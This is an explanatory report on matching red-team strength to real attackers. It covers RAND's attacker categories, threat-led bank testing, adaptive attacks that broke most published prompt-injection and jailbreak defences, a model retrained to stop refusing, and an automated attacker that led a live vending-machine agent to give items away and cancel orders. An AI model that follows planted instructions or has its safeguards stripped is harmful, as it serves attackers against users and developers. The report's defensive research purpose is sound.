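# Estimating what real attackers can do before deciding how strong a red team should be

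## What a red team stands in for, and how attackers are ranked

A red team is a group of people, or a set of programs, that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find out how well the system holds. Computer security has a long history of red teaming, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The red team stands in for the criminals, spies and angry former employees the owner is worried about, because waiting to learn from a real attack would mean suffering the damage. Its results are therefore evidence about real attackers only to the extent that it resembles them, and somebody has to estimate how close the resemblance is.

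Security specialists call a person or group that attacks or misuses systems in the real world a threat actor. A threat model describes who the actor is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how red teams that attack ordinary computer networks use these ideas. Before starting, the team and its host agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope, the threat model and the legal limits. The team then works out the goals, resources and habits of particular threat actors so it can attack roughly as they would.

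AI red teams adopted the name but not most of this preparation. Sinha and colleagues compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on the older kind, and none of the AI papers mentioned a pre-engagement stage, in which a network red team and its host agree on terms. They also relay a complaint about research on jailbreaks, the inputs that get a model to do what its maker tried to prevent. According to that complaint, much of the research leaves the attacker unspecified and aims for small gains in success rate, sometimes for material that a web search would turn up.

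### Two things to attack

The target may be an AI model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harm, such as trained refusals, filters, account monitoring and bans. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK government's AI Security Institute sorts safeguards by function. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep threat actors off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working as new jailbreaks appear. The institute treats red-team results as one kind of evidence that safeguards suffice, alongside tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. It also advises developers to state which threat actors they have in mind when they say what their safeguards must prevent. A red team in this setting plays a user with an account who wants help with a weapon or a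 hack.

The target may instead be an organisation that builds or uses AI models. The red team then acts as an intruder and tries to break in, perhaps to reach a model's weights, the learned parameters that make up the model. The two settings are connected because a thief who has the weights can run the model without filters or account monitoring. If the weights are poorly secured, even good safeguards stop only people who cannot steal them.

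### Where a red team and an attacker differ

Skill is the obvious difference, and it comes in several kinds. Someone who is very good at jailbreaks, for example, may know no virology or programming. Time also differs, because a test ends on an agreed date while an attacker can continue for as long as they like. Money buys tools, accounts and other people's work. Computing power matters when an attacker runs thousands of automated attempts or retrains a model to remove its refusals.

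Access to models has become a separate resource for attackers. It includes which models they can use as helpers and what kind of access they have to the target. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service, where staff can monitor and ban them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, then run and alter it without the maker being able to monitor or stop them.

Knowledge of the target often favours the red team, since a developer can tell its own testers how the filters work, while an outsider has to find out by probing. Inside help usually favours the attacker, who may have a friend or a bribed employee inside the organisation. It is harder to say which side has the advantage in tolerance of being caught. A red team has permission, so it faces no penalty if discovered, whereas a criminal risks prison and a government hacker working from home soil risks little. But that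 permission has limits, and few owners would let a red team blackmail their staff.

A red team can be stronger than real attackers in some respects and weaker in others. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judges that model testers are probably more capable than amateurs and possibly less capable than nation-states. Nobody outside government can easily check the comparison with nation-states, because states' capabilities are classified. The paper adds that a safety argument may rely on testers having access that attackers lack, and that such an argument fails if someone steals the model's weights.

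### RAND's five categories

Comparing eight resources one at a time is slow, and people who plan defences tend to want a ranking. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, published one in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that other researchers have since used. It sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, and draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each category describes an operation, so one hacker group can appear in different categories depending on how much effort it puts into a target. Each category covers operations comparable to the one it describes or weaker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions, which give these figures.

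| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
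| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

An OC1 attacker starts with no infrastructure and no foothold in the target. This category includes many hobbyist hackers, and more experienced hackers when they use the same crude attack on many targets indiscriminately.

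OC2 is still one person with no existing access to the target, but a professional who already has servers and tools set up. This level includes many individual professional hackers, as well as capable groups working on a target that is a low priority for them.

OC3 includes well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist organisations, all with major attack infrastructure and no prior access. It also includes disgruntled employees, who may have no money and little hacking skill but do have a building pass and a login. RAND grouped these outsiders and insiders together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. A red team that plays a criminal gang from the outside therefore tests only part of OC3.

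At OC4, the attackers include hackers and specialists in human intelligence and physical operations, and a state gives them legal cover and intercepts communications for them. Many foreign intelligence agencies operate at this level. The strongest states run such operations routinely and can carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the few operations those states want most, which use infrastructure and access built up over decades.

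The categories are unevenly spaced, with budgets rising tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. Public evidence is thinnest for the top categories. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, and many of those with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Budgets can also mislead at the top of the scale, because a state that built its tools years ago pays far less for its next attack than a newcomer would.

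### What a scale made for theft leaves out

RAND created the scale in 2024 to analyze the theft of model weights and explicitly excluded misuse of a model through its ordinary interface. People still apply the scale to misuse, which is reasonable as long as they recognize what it leaves out.

RAND's categories don't include the number of attackers. RAND's experts rated the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. A leading state may make only a few attempts at theft, but a public chatbot can face many amateurs, and one of them can post a working jailbreak for the rest. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used RAND's categories in nine scenarios of AI-assisted hacking and had to add the number of actors and the attempts each makes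 per year as separate quantities.

RAND's ranking also leaves out knowledge of anything other than hacking and spying, although a person who wants to make a pathogen needs to know biology. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes rating attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication with AI models, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang's example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience, who don't fit any single level of RAND's ranking. But with four levels for infrastructure and five for each of the other attributes, Zhang's scheme allows 12,500 different attackers, and a tester still has to pick a few.

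AI developers have hardly agreed on their own terms for describing attackers. Zhang read the safety frameworks that twelve of them had published by April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker in the fields of mass-casualty weapons and hacking. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia gave none. Amazon's policy on weapons refers to "a non-subject matter expert". Magic, a small developer, gave the most specific description, of a talented computer science undergraduate with malicious intent, three months and $1 million of computing power. That student is hard to place on RAND's scale because they are one person with the skills of OC1 or perhaps OC2 but the budget of OC3.

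Google DeepMind does use the scale in its framework, which Zhang also quotes, and its reasoning connects the two settings. It argues that the low-to-medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal the model. If that is right, a developer only needs to guard the weights against a weaker thief. But this assumes that the thief is also the person who wants the weapon, and a capable thief could instead sell or publish the weights.

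RAND's definitions also leave out the AI models that an attacker can use. This was a small omission in 2024. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking capability much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without expertise. An amateur with $1,000 still counts as OC1 by headcount and budget, but may no longer attack at that level. Being caught can also matter less in misuse, because a banned chatbot user loses an account and can try to open another, while an intruder whom defenders discover may lose months of work.

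### Two ways to get the strength wrong

A test that is too weak gives false assurance. The US Defense Department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that checks whether military systems work under realistic conditions, has long documented this problem in the department's own tests. In one annual report, DOT&E described a gap between the department's red teams and the most advanced attackers, and warned that unrepresentative tests could give network owners a "false sense of confidence". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s cybersecurity tests aren’t realistic, tough enough* (2022) lists the shortcomings DOT&E found most often: too little time on the network, limited tools, unrealistic rules of engagement and no planning for a whole campaign. A year later, DOT&E was still reporting that shortages of staff and resources limited its tests against red teams playing nation-states,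 and its review of fiscal year 2023 again asked for more red-team resources. If the Pentagon struggles to imitate a foreign state convincingly, an AI company that buys a few weeks of testing is unlikely to get a convincing imitation.

A test that is too strong fails every defence. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, the institute's evaluations covered 22 anonymised models and 1.8 million attempts, and every model proved vulnerable to jailbreaks. That finding is useful, and the individual breaks may show a developer what to repair. But a buyer cannot tell from it alone which model is harder to break, or whether an amateur would have succeeded.

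An owner who counts every break as a failure has little choice but to keep adding restrictions. For a model, this means broader refusals, stricter filters, identity checks or no release at all, which mostly affect legitimate users, such as a biologist with an ordinary question about a virus. Inside an organisation, the restrictions fall on staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting a developer's research techniques and know-how from OC4 and OC5 attackers would require measures such as isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these measures to change how the organisation works. That disruption may be justified if a foreign intelligence service is after the research, but it isn't worthwhile if the most likely intruder is a lone professional looking for an easy target.

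Staff and customers complain about excessive restrictions within days, but an inadequate test gives reassuring results, so nobody notices the error until an attacker gets in.

### Twenty expert hours

Suppose a developer pays an experienced jailbreaker to attack a new model, and after 20 hours the jailbreaker has not succeeded. What has the developer learned?

The expert's failure is useful evidence about what a single OC1 attacker, an amateur, could do. RAND assumes this attacker has several days. Three eight-hour days make 24 hours, close to the length of the test, and the expert is more skilled than an amateur. The developer can reasonably expect that a lone amateur would fail too, though the expert's failure in one test could have been luck.

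Against an OC3 group, the same result means very little. Ten professionals working 160 hours a month for three months put in 4,800 hours, which is 240 times the length of the test, and the expert no longer has an advantage in skill. The group could spend 200 hours finding a way in and still have 4,600 left to use it. An OC4 operation, with 100 people each working about 1,900 hours over a year, would put in around 9,500 times the length of the test.

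Even the reassurance about OC1 applies only to a single amateur working by hand. It weakens if a thousand amateurs try, or if one leaves an AI agent running overnight, because the hours an attacker personally spends are then no longer a good measure of the attack.

Views on how strong a red team a developer should hire fall roughly into three camps. Some people hold that a red team should mount the strongest attack anyone can build, because a defence that survives it should also survive weaker ones. Others would match the red team to the attackers investigators have observed, so that effort goes toward stopping the attacks that cause harm. A third group would specify a reference attacker in advance, as nuclear security planners do with a "design basis threat", and require the defence to withstand that attacker.

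## The case for testing against the strongest attack possible

People who want a red team to attack as hard as it can draw on an old argument from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, was that an enemy should be able to steal the whole system without causing trouble, so that only the key, which users can easily change, has to stay secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads this as advice for all kinds of security. Designers should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace, because any secret is a place where the system can break.

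Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) likewise assumes that the enemy "knows the system being used". Shannon defended this assumption against the objection that real enemies often don't, calling it "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect outsiders to find the system out eventually. The same holds for the safeguards on an AI model. A developer may keep a filter's workings confidential, but users can probe it every day, and employees who know how it works can leave.

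Kerckhoffs's principle concerns what the attacker knows, not how much time or money the attacker has. Shannon's "Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems" treats knowledge and resources separately. One part assumes an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, and another covers how much work it takes to break a cipher in practice. People who favour testing against the strongest possible attack usually assume an attacker who both knows the design and has plenty of computing power. This is workable in cryptography because breaking a good cipher would take more computation than any attacker could carry out. AI safeguards have no comparable margin, so assuming ample resources is a much harsher test for them.

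### Why old attacks make a poor test

Suppose a developer collects jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, trains the new model to refuse them, and reports that almost none succeed. This shows that the model resists attacks the developer already knew about. A real attacker sees the new defence before choosing what to try. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. On this view, a defence that has faced only old attacks has not really been tested.

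Researchers learned to test against the strongest possible attack from work on image-recognition systems, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that defences published at top conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. They argue that language-model researchers have forgotten this lesson and now test defences less well than image researchers did a decade earlier.

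Copying makes the argument stronger, since anyone can use a jailbreak that somebody else has posted. If a thousand people want a model's help with something harmful and one of them is an expert who posts jailbreaks, the defence has to withstand the expert, even if the other 999 would have given up on their own.

### Twelve defences against four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences. Some of the defences target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for somebody else. The defences fall into four families:

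- Three add wording to the model's instructions to keep it on its task.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks.
- Four use a separate filter to flag suspicious text.
- Two run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first used the model's internal calculations to improve an attack step by step. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for success. The third was an automated search in which a language model kept rewriting its most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people in a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. They picked the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defence rather than running every attack on all twelve.

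Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For one model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time against a well-known training method called Circuit Breakers. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results from the automated search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, with each defence protecting the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

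| Defence | Success of a fixed, old attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (wording) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (wording) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
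| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON look perfect in the second column and poor in the third. Anyone who had tested them only with the old attack would have chosen either with confidence.

On the 29 scenarios that both human contestants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The contestants' combined score was perfect because many people worked on each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly ahead of the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

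Most individual attempts failed, and on one challenge, with GPT-5 Mini as the model, only about one submission in 500 worked. That rate can understate the risk, because whoever wrote the successful text could have shared it, and the next person to use it would not have needed 500 tries.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that no experiment proves a defence robust, and that the most a good one can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after a serious attempt. They say they tested only whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. That choice follows from their view of security, but an owner would need to know the difficulty to compare the attack with what a particular criminal or spy could do.

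### A developer plays the well-resourced misuser

OpenAI applied similar reasoning before releasing an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, because it had to consider what people would do to the model afterwards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a developer cannot add safeguards to such a model after release or revoke anyone's access. Checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests would therefore test a safeguard that any capable user can remove.

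In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to cause harm, as an attacker would. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to gather specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. That budget starts at the upper limit of OC3, the level for criminal syndicates on RAND's scale.

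They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, using web browsing for biology and 264 practice challenges for hacking. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, and a red team that tested only that model would have reported that score. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline.

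The release decision depended on two comparisons. The first was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the rest. The two were about level on a group of outside biology tests. The retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3 at hacking, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

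Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, open-weight models that people could already download. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one rival came close. The rivals had not been retrained, so the true gap was probably smaller. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High threshold even after retraining, and the company released it. OpenAI later applied the same estimate to the gpt-oss-safeguard models, variants it had trained without extra biology or hacking data. A credible upper limit can be reused in this way, but a list of blocked jailbreaks would have had to be redone for the new models.

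It is less clear how credible the limit was. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. OpenAI did not publish its thresholds for High or its reasons for them. This matters because o3, the model used for comparison, had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, so much depended on the fourth. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were fairly small and their software tools simple, and that a better effort might have revealed more capability in the model. They also warn that many releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could add up to a serious danger.

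METR also notes that OpenAI's threat model left out anyone with more resources than the imagined adversary, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own research and then publishes the result. OpenAI had therefore chosen a strong attacker and called it the worst case. This may be unavoidable, since a literal worst case would include state attackers and future discoveries. But someone then has to defend the choice of budget and skills, and calling the test "worst-case" tends to hide that a choice was made.

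### Strong search with limited access

Automated red teams can keep an attack strong while giving up some of the tester's privileges. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a program for finding attacks on the company's browser agent before outsiders do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious program. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and practised against a range of other models. It earned a reward when an attack worked, while those models earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models, making it the largest published safety run of this kind.

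The rules of the exercise limited GPT-Red much more than its budget did. It could change one response from a tool the target was using, such as a single search result, or a few unimportant files, but not files the target trusts, like the user's standing instructions. It saw the user's latest message and could try its attacks on the target a limited number of times, and automatic checks threw out attempts that broke the rules. Its position was close to that of a criminal who controls one web page and hopes an agent will read it, but GPT-Red had information such a criminal would rarely get. It sometimes saw a full record of what the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

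Even with those limits, GPT-Red was a strong attacker. OpenAI re-created a contest in which people had tried to plant instructions for AI agents, with GPT-5.1 as the target. According to OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the program succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. It also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack GPT-Red never considered.

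OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the contest scenarios, the attacks' success rate fell below 4%. That figure overstates what real attackers would achieve, because OpenAI ran the test without its other protections. When GPT-Red attacked through the chat itself, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability. GPT-5.6 did less well against especially strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had held back from training, with resistance rates ranging from just over 50% to 89%.

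The argument about adaptive attacks is also a reason to treat the low figures with caution. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the final test, GPT-Red could query the new model and adjust, but it could not retrain, so in effect the defender had adapted last. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 would be a fairer test of the strongest-attack standard, and the 4% figure might not hold. Nasr and colleagues warned in general terms that developers should not treat any automated attack as the target to beat.

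### Ranking, access and cost

Testing with a strong attacker produces more information than pass or fail, so it can help people choose between defences even when all of them fail, which critics dispute. In the table above, PIGuard raised the typical number of queries from 13 to 46 and stopped the search in 29% of cases, while Spotlighting changed almost nothing. GPT-Red's success rate fell from one OpenAI model to the next. A tester who reports the effort behind each break can therefore rank defences, although the ranking still doesn't show which real attackers would make that effort. Nasr and colleagues say their own results do not rank the twelve defences, because the tests behind them differ.

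Some agents can pass even the strict standard because they fix their plan of action before reading any outside text, so planted instructions cannot redirect them. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. Supporters of the strict standard can fairly answer that it succeeds if it steers designers toward protections that hold because of how the system is built.

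The objection about access is harder to answer. Someone with an ordinary account can't use an attack that relies on a model's internal calculations. The automated search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. Even the human contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, learned at once whether they had succeeded, and ran no risk of a ban. Someone who hides a sentence in an email and waits has none of these advantages. A developer whose main protection is spotting and banning suspicious accounts would learn little from a red team that can't be banned.

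A tester can measure how much the extra access matters. Against MELON, the defence with the hidden check, the search succeeded 76% of the time on one model with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, which is useful but far too little to rely on. The contestants also did not know which defences they faced, and they still broke every challenge.

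These results favour setting the strength of the search separately from the breadth of access, as OpenAI tried to do with GPT-Red. A red team can assume that outsiders will find or buy clever attacks and still limit itself to the places an outsider could reach. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to judge what an outsider can reach, and a bribed employee or a thief with the model's weights can reach a great deal.

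Two of the filters in the table also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, and the search still got past them most of the time. Some filters are still worth keeping, since Nasr and colleagues grant that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Critics add that real attackers mostly use simple means, so the money spent on testing against the strongest attack might do more good elsewhere.

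The best reply is that strong attacks are getting easier to carry out. The automated search that beat most of the defences ran on a commercial model, used no new attack ideas, and typically needed a few dozen queries. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when asked to write a single attack, with no chance to practise on the target. Anyone with an account can now do work that required an expert a few years ago. Outsiders can't easily get an attacker like GPT-Red, because few organisations could pay to train one and OpenAI keeps its own in-house. That protection will last only until outsiders get models as good, including open-weight ones.

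The owner of a closed model can watch for new attacks, change a filter within days and test again next month, so testing against today's likely attackers may be enough for now. Open weights stay in circulation, and people will attack them with tools that don't exist yet, so the strongest attack a developer can mount now probably underestimates what the model will face.

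## The case for testing against the attackers actually observed

Professional network defenders tend to worry more about the most likely attack than the strongest one. Their budgets are limited, so they want to spend them where attacks really come from, and they expect attackers to limit their own effort too. Sinha and colleagues write that adversaries "follow the path of least resistance" and don't care whether the weak point is an AI model or the ordinary software around it. On this view, a red team that spends a month finding an ingenious way past a filter has tested the wrong thing if a stolen password would have given access to the same system.

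The approach works only if somebody knows a good deal about the attackers. Security firms, governments and large companies employ threat intelligence analysts, who collect and analyze evidence about who attacks, how, and with what resources.

### From incidents to attackers

Estimating what attackers can do starts with collecting evidence, much of it left behind in earlier break-ins. In its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing banks, the European Central Bank also expects analysts to read public websites, private forums and chat channels, use human sources, and cover several languages.

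Analysts then group incidents that seem to be the work of the same people because the intruders used the same servers, malicious program or odd habits. They name each group and treat it as one threat actor, often without learning who the people are. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, calls its approach "strictly technical, evidence-based". Analysts can still easily mistake two gangs for one if both bought the same tool.

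Analysts commonly use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to record what each group does. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue as a grid. Its columns are tactics, the goals an intruder has at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. Each column lists techniques, the methods attackers have used to reach that goal. A red team can look up a group's known techniques and try them, while the defenders check which ones their monitoring catches. But an entry shows only that a group used a technique, not what else the group could have done.

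Analysts also judge intent and capability. Norges Bank's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance*, written for tests of Norwegian financial firms, calls for a long list of possible attackers ranked on both. An attacker may have one without the other, such as a foreign intelligence service that could break into a small insurer but has no reason to, or an angry customer who wants to but doesn't know how.

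Finally, analysts state how sure they are. British government assessors use a fixed "probability yardstick" that assigns each phrase a range of likelihoods. A "realistic possibility", for example, means a little under even odds. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2025, contains examples of these phrases.

| Phrase | Judgement |
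|---|---|
| Almost certain | Attackers already use AI to improve existing methods, such as researching victims and writing basic malware |
| Highly likely | Skilled criminals will work on getting around models' safeguards, so that they can sell AI hacking tools as a service |
| Likely | Technical surprise |
| Realistic possibility | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
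| Unlikely | Somebody develops fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Remote chance | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

Judgements like these help a red team set priorities. Most tests should include attacks that are almost certain, and a team may reasonably leave an unlikely attack for later unless it would do enormous damage.

### How a bank's red team gets its orders

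British regulators have run threat-led tests of banks for more than a decade under a scheme called CBEST; the Bank of England (2024) marked its tenth anniversary. From the start, the scheme was meant to consider more than likelihood. At the launch, ITPro reported in *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework* that the results should show how well a firm could withstand the attacks that current intelligence ranked highest on probability and impact combined.

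The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* assigns separate roles to the regulator, a small control group inside the firm, a company that supplies the intelligence and a company that carries out the attack. A regulator can ask for a test as part of its regular supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one.

TIBER-EU, the ECB's framework, follows much the same plan. Adopting it is voluntary, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires some financial firms to do this kind of testing. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), they must do it at least every three years. The detailed rules, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), cover the most systemically important banks, payment companies that handle more than €150 billion a year, clearing houses, the largest trading venues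 and some big insurers, unless the authority decides that testing a particular firm isn't justified.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Outside analysts study the firm and its likely attackers and propose scenarios | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Test plan | The red team turns the chosen scenarios into targets, routes and limits | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Live test | The red team attacks the firm's working systems | At least 12 weeks |
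| Reports and replay | Attackers and defenders write up what they did, then go through it together | Up to 10 weeks |
| Summary and repair plan | The firm reports its findings and how it will fix them | Up to 8 weeks after the authority accepts the reports |

A control team of a few trusted employees runs the test, and its leader picks at least three scenarios from the analysts' proposals. One must involve a loss of service, one tampering with data and one a leak. The firm's defenders, called the blue team, don't know about the test, because they would be more alert than usual if they did. Test managers from the authority approve the main documents and follow the test throughout. The ECB wants the test to end with a list of strengths and weaknesses, not a pass or a fail.

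An external red team of this kind needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. In the smallest legal test, three people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks put in 1,440 hours. That is less than a third of the 4,800 hours that the attacker they most resemble, a criminal syndicate in RAND's OC3 category, would put in. Many firms will hire more than the minimum.

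The ECB accepts that real attackers have more time and fewer scruples than a red team, and it compensates with "leg-ups". When the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it some information or access, such as a way into the internal network, so that it can go on to the next stage. The firm should reveal only what an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. Leg-ups make good use of a short test, but a red team that reaches the payment system from a login the bank supplied has shown only what an intruder could do once inside. Someone still has to estimate how hard it is to get that login.

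### A profile becomes a brief

An AI developer can use the same method. For example, a company's analysts might decide that its most likely serious attacker is an extortion gang. The red team could then get most of what it needs to know from the gang's profile.

| The analysts' profile | The red team's brief |
|---|---|
| Eight experienced criminals who steal private data and demand money to keep it private | The target is the store of customers' conversations, and nobody tries for the model's weights |
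| Six weeks per campaign, divided among about five victims | 384 hours, or three testers for a little over three weeks |
| Buys stolen logins and uses public tools, with no sign of secret software flaws | The company supplies one ordinary employee's login, and testers use only public tools |
| Uses an open-weight model to write convincing messages | Testers get the same model |
| Highly likely to approach staff by email, with a realistic possibility of bribing a contractor | Two-thirds of the hours go to the email route and the rest to what a contractor could reach |

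If the testers reach the conversations within their 384 hours, the company should treat the weakness they used as urgent. A weakness that takes 3,000 hours to find matters too, but this gang would probably have given up long before then. The profile's least reliable figure is its count of five victims. If the gang concentrated on this company alone, it would have 1,920 hours, and the test would have been far too short.

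### Stop signs, spam and phishing pages

Machine-learning researchers had a version of this argument before chatbots were common. Many were working on defences against changes to a picture too small for a person to notice. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real attacker who would be limited to such changes and found no convincing example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers will put up with it.

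Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, to say who moves first, and to give at least one realistic case for any set of rules they study. When attackers move first, the defender can collect examples of their attacks and train against them. A spam filter that its owner updates every day is close to this situation, so observed attacks are a good guide there. The developer of a released open-weight model has moved first, so the model's defences have to hold against any attack that follows.

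Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) state their conclusion in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient tells an attacker how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, and many of the strongest attacks in the research literature depend on it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company on about 9,000 web pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the few others they examined closely, they found tricks that attackers had known for decades.

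This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones, because the sample included only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. A page that fooled it completely would have been left out. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their case in 2023, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence has not changed much in network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the lack of any concrete case.

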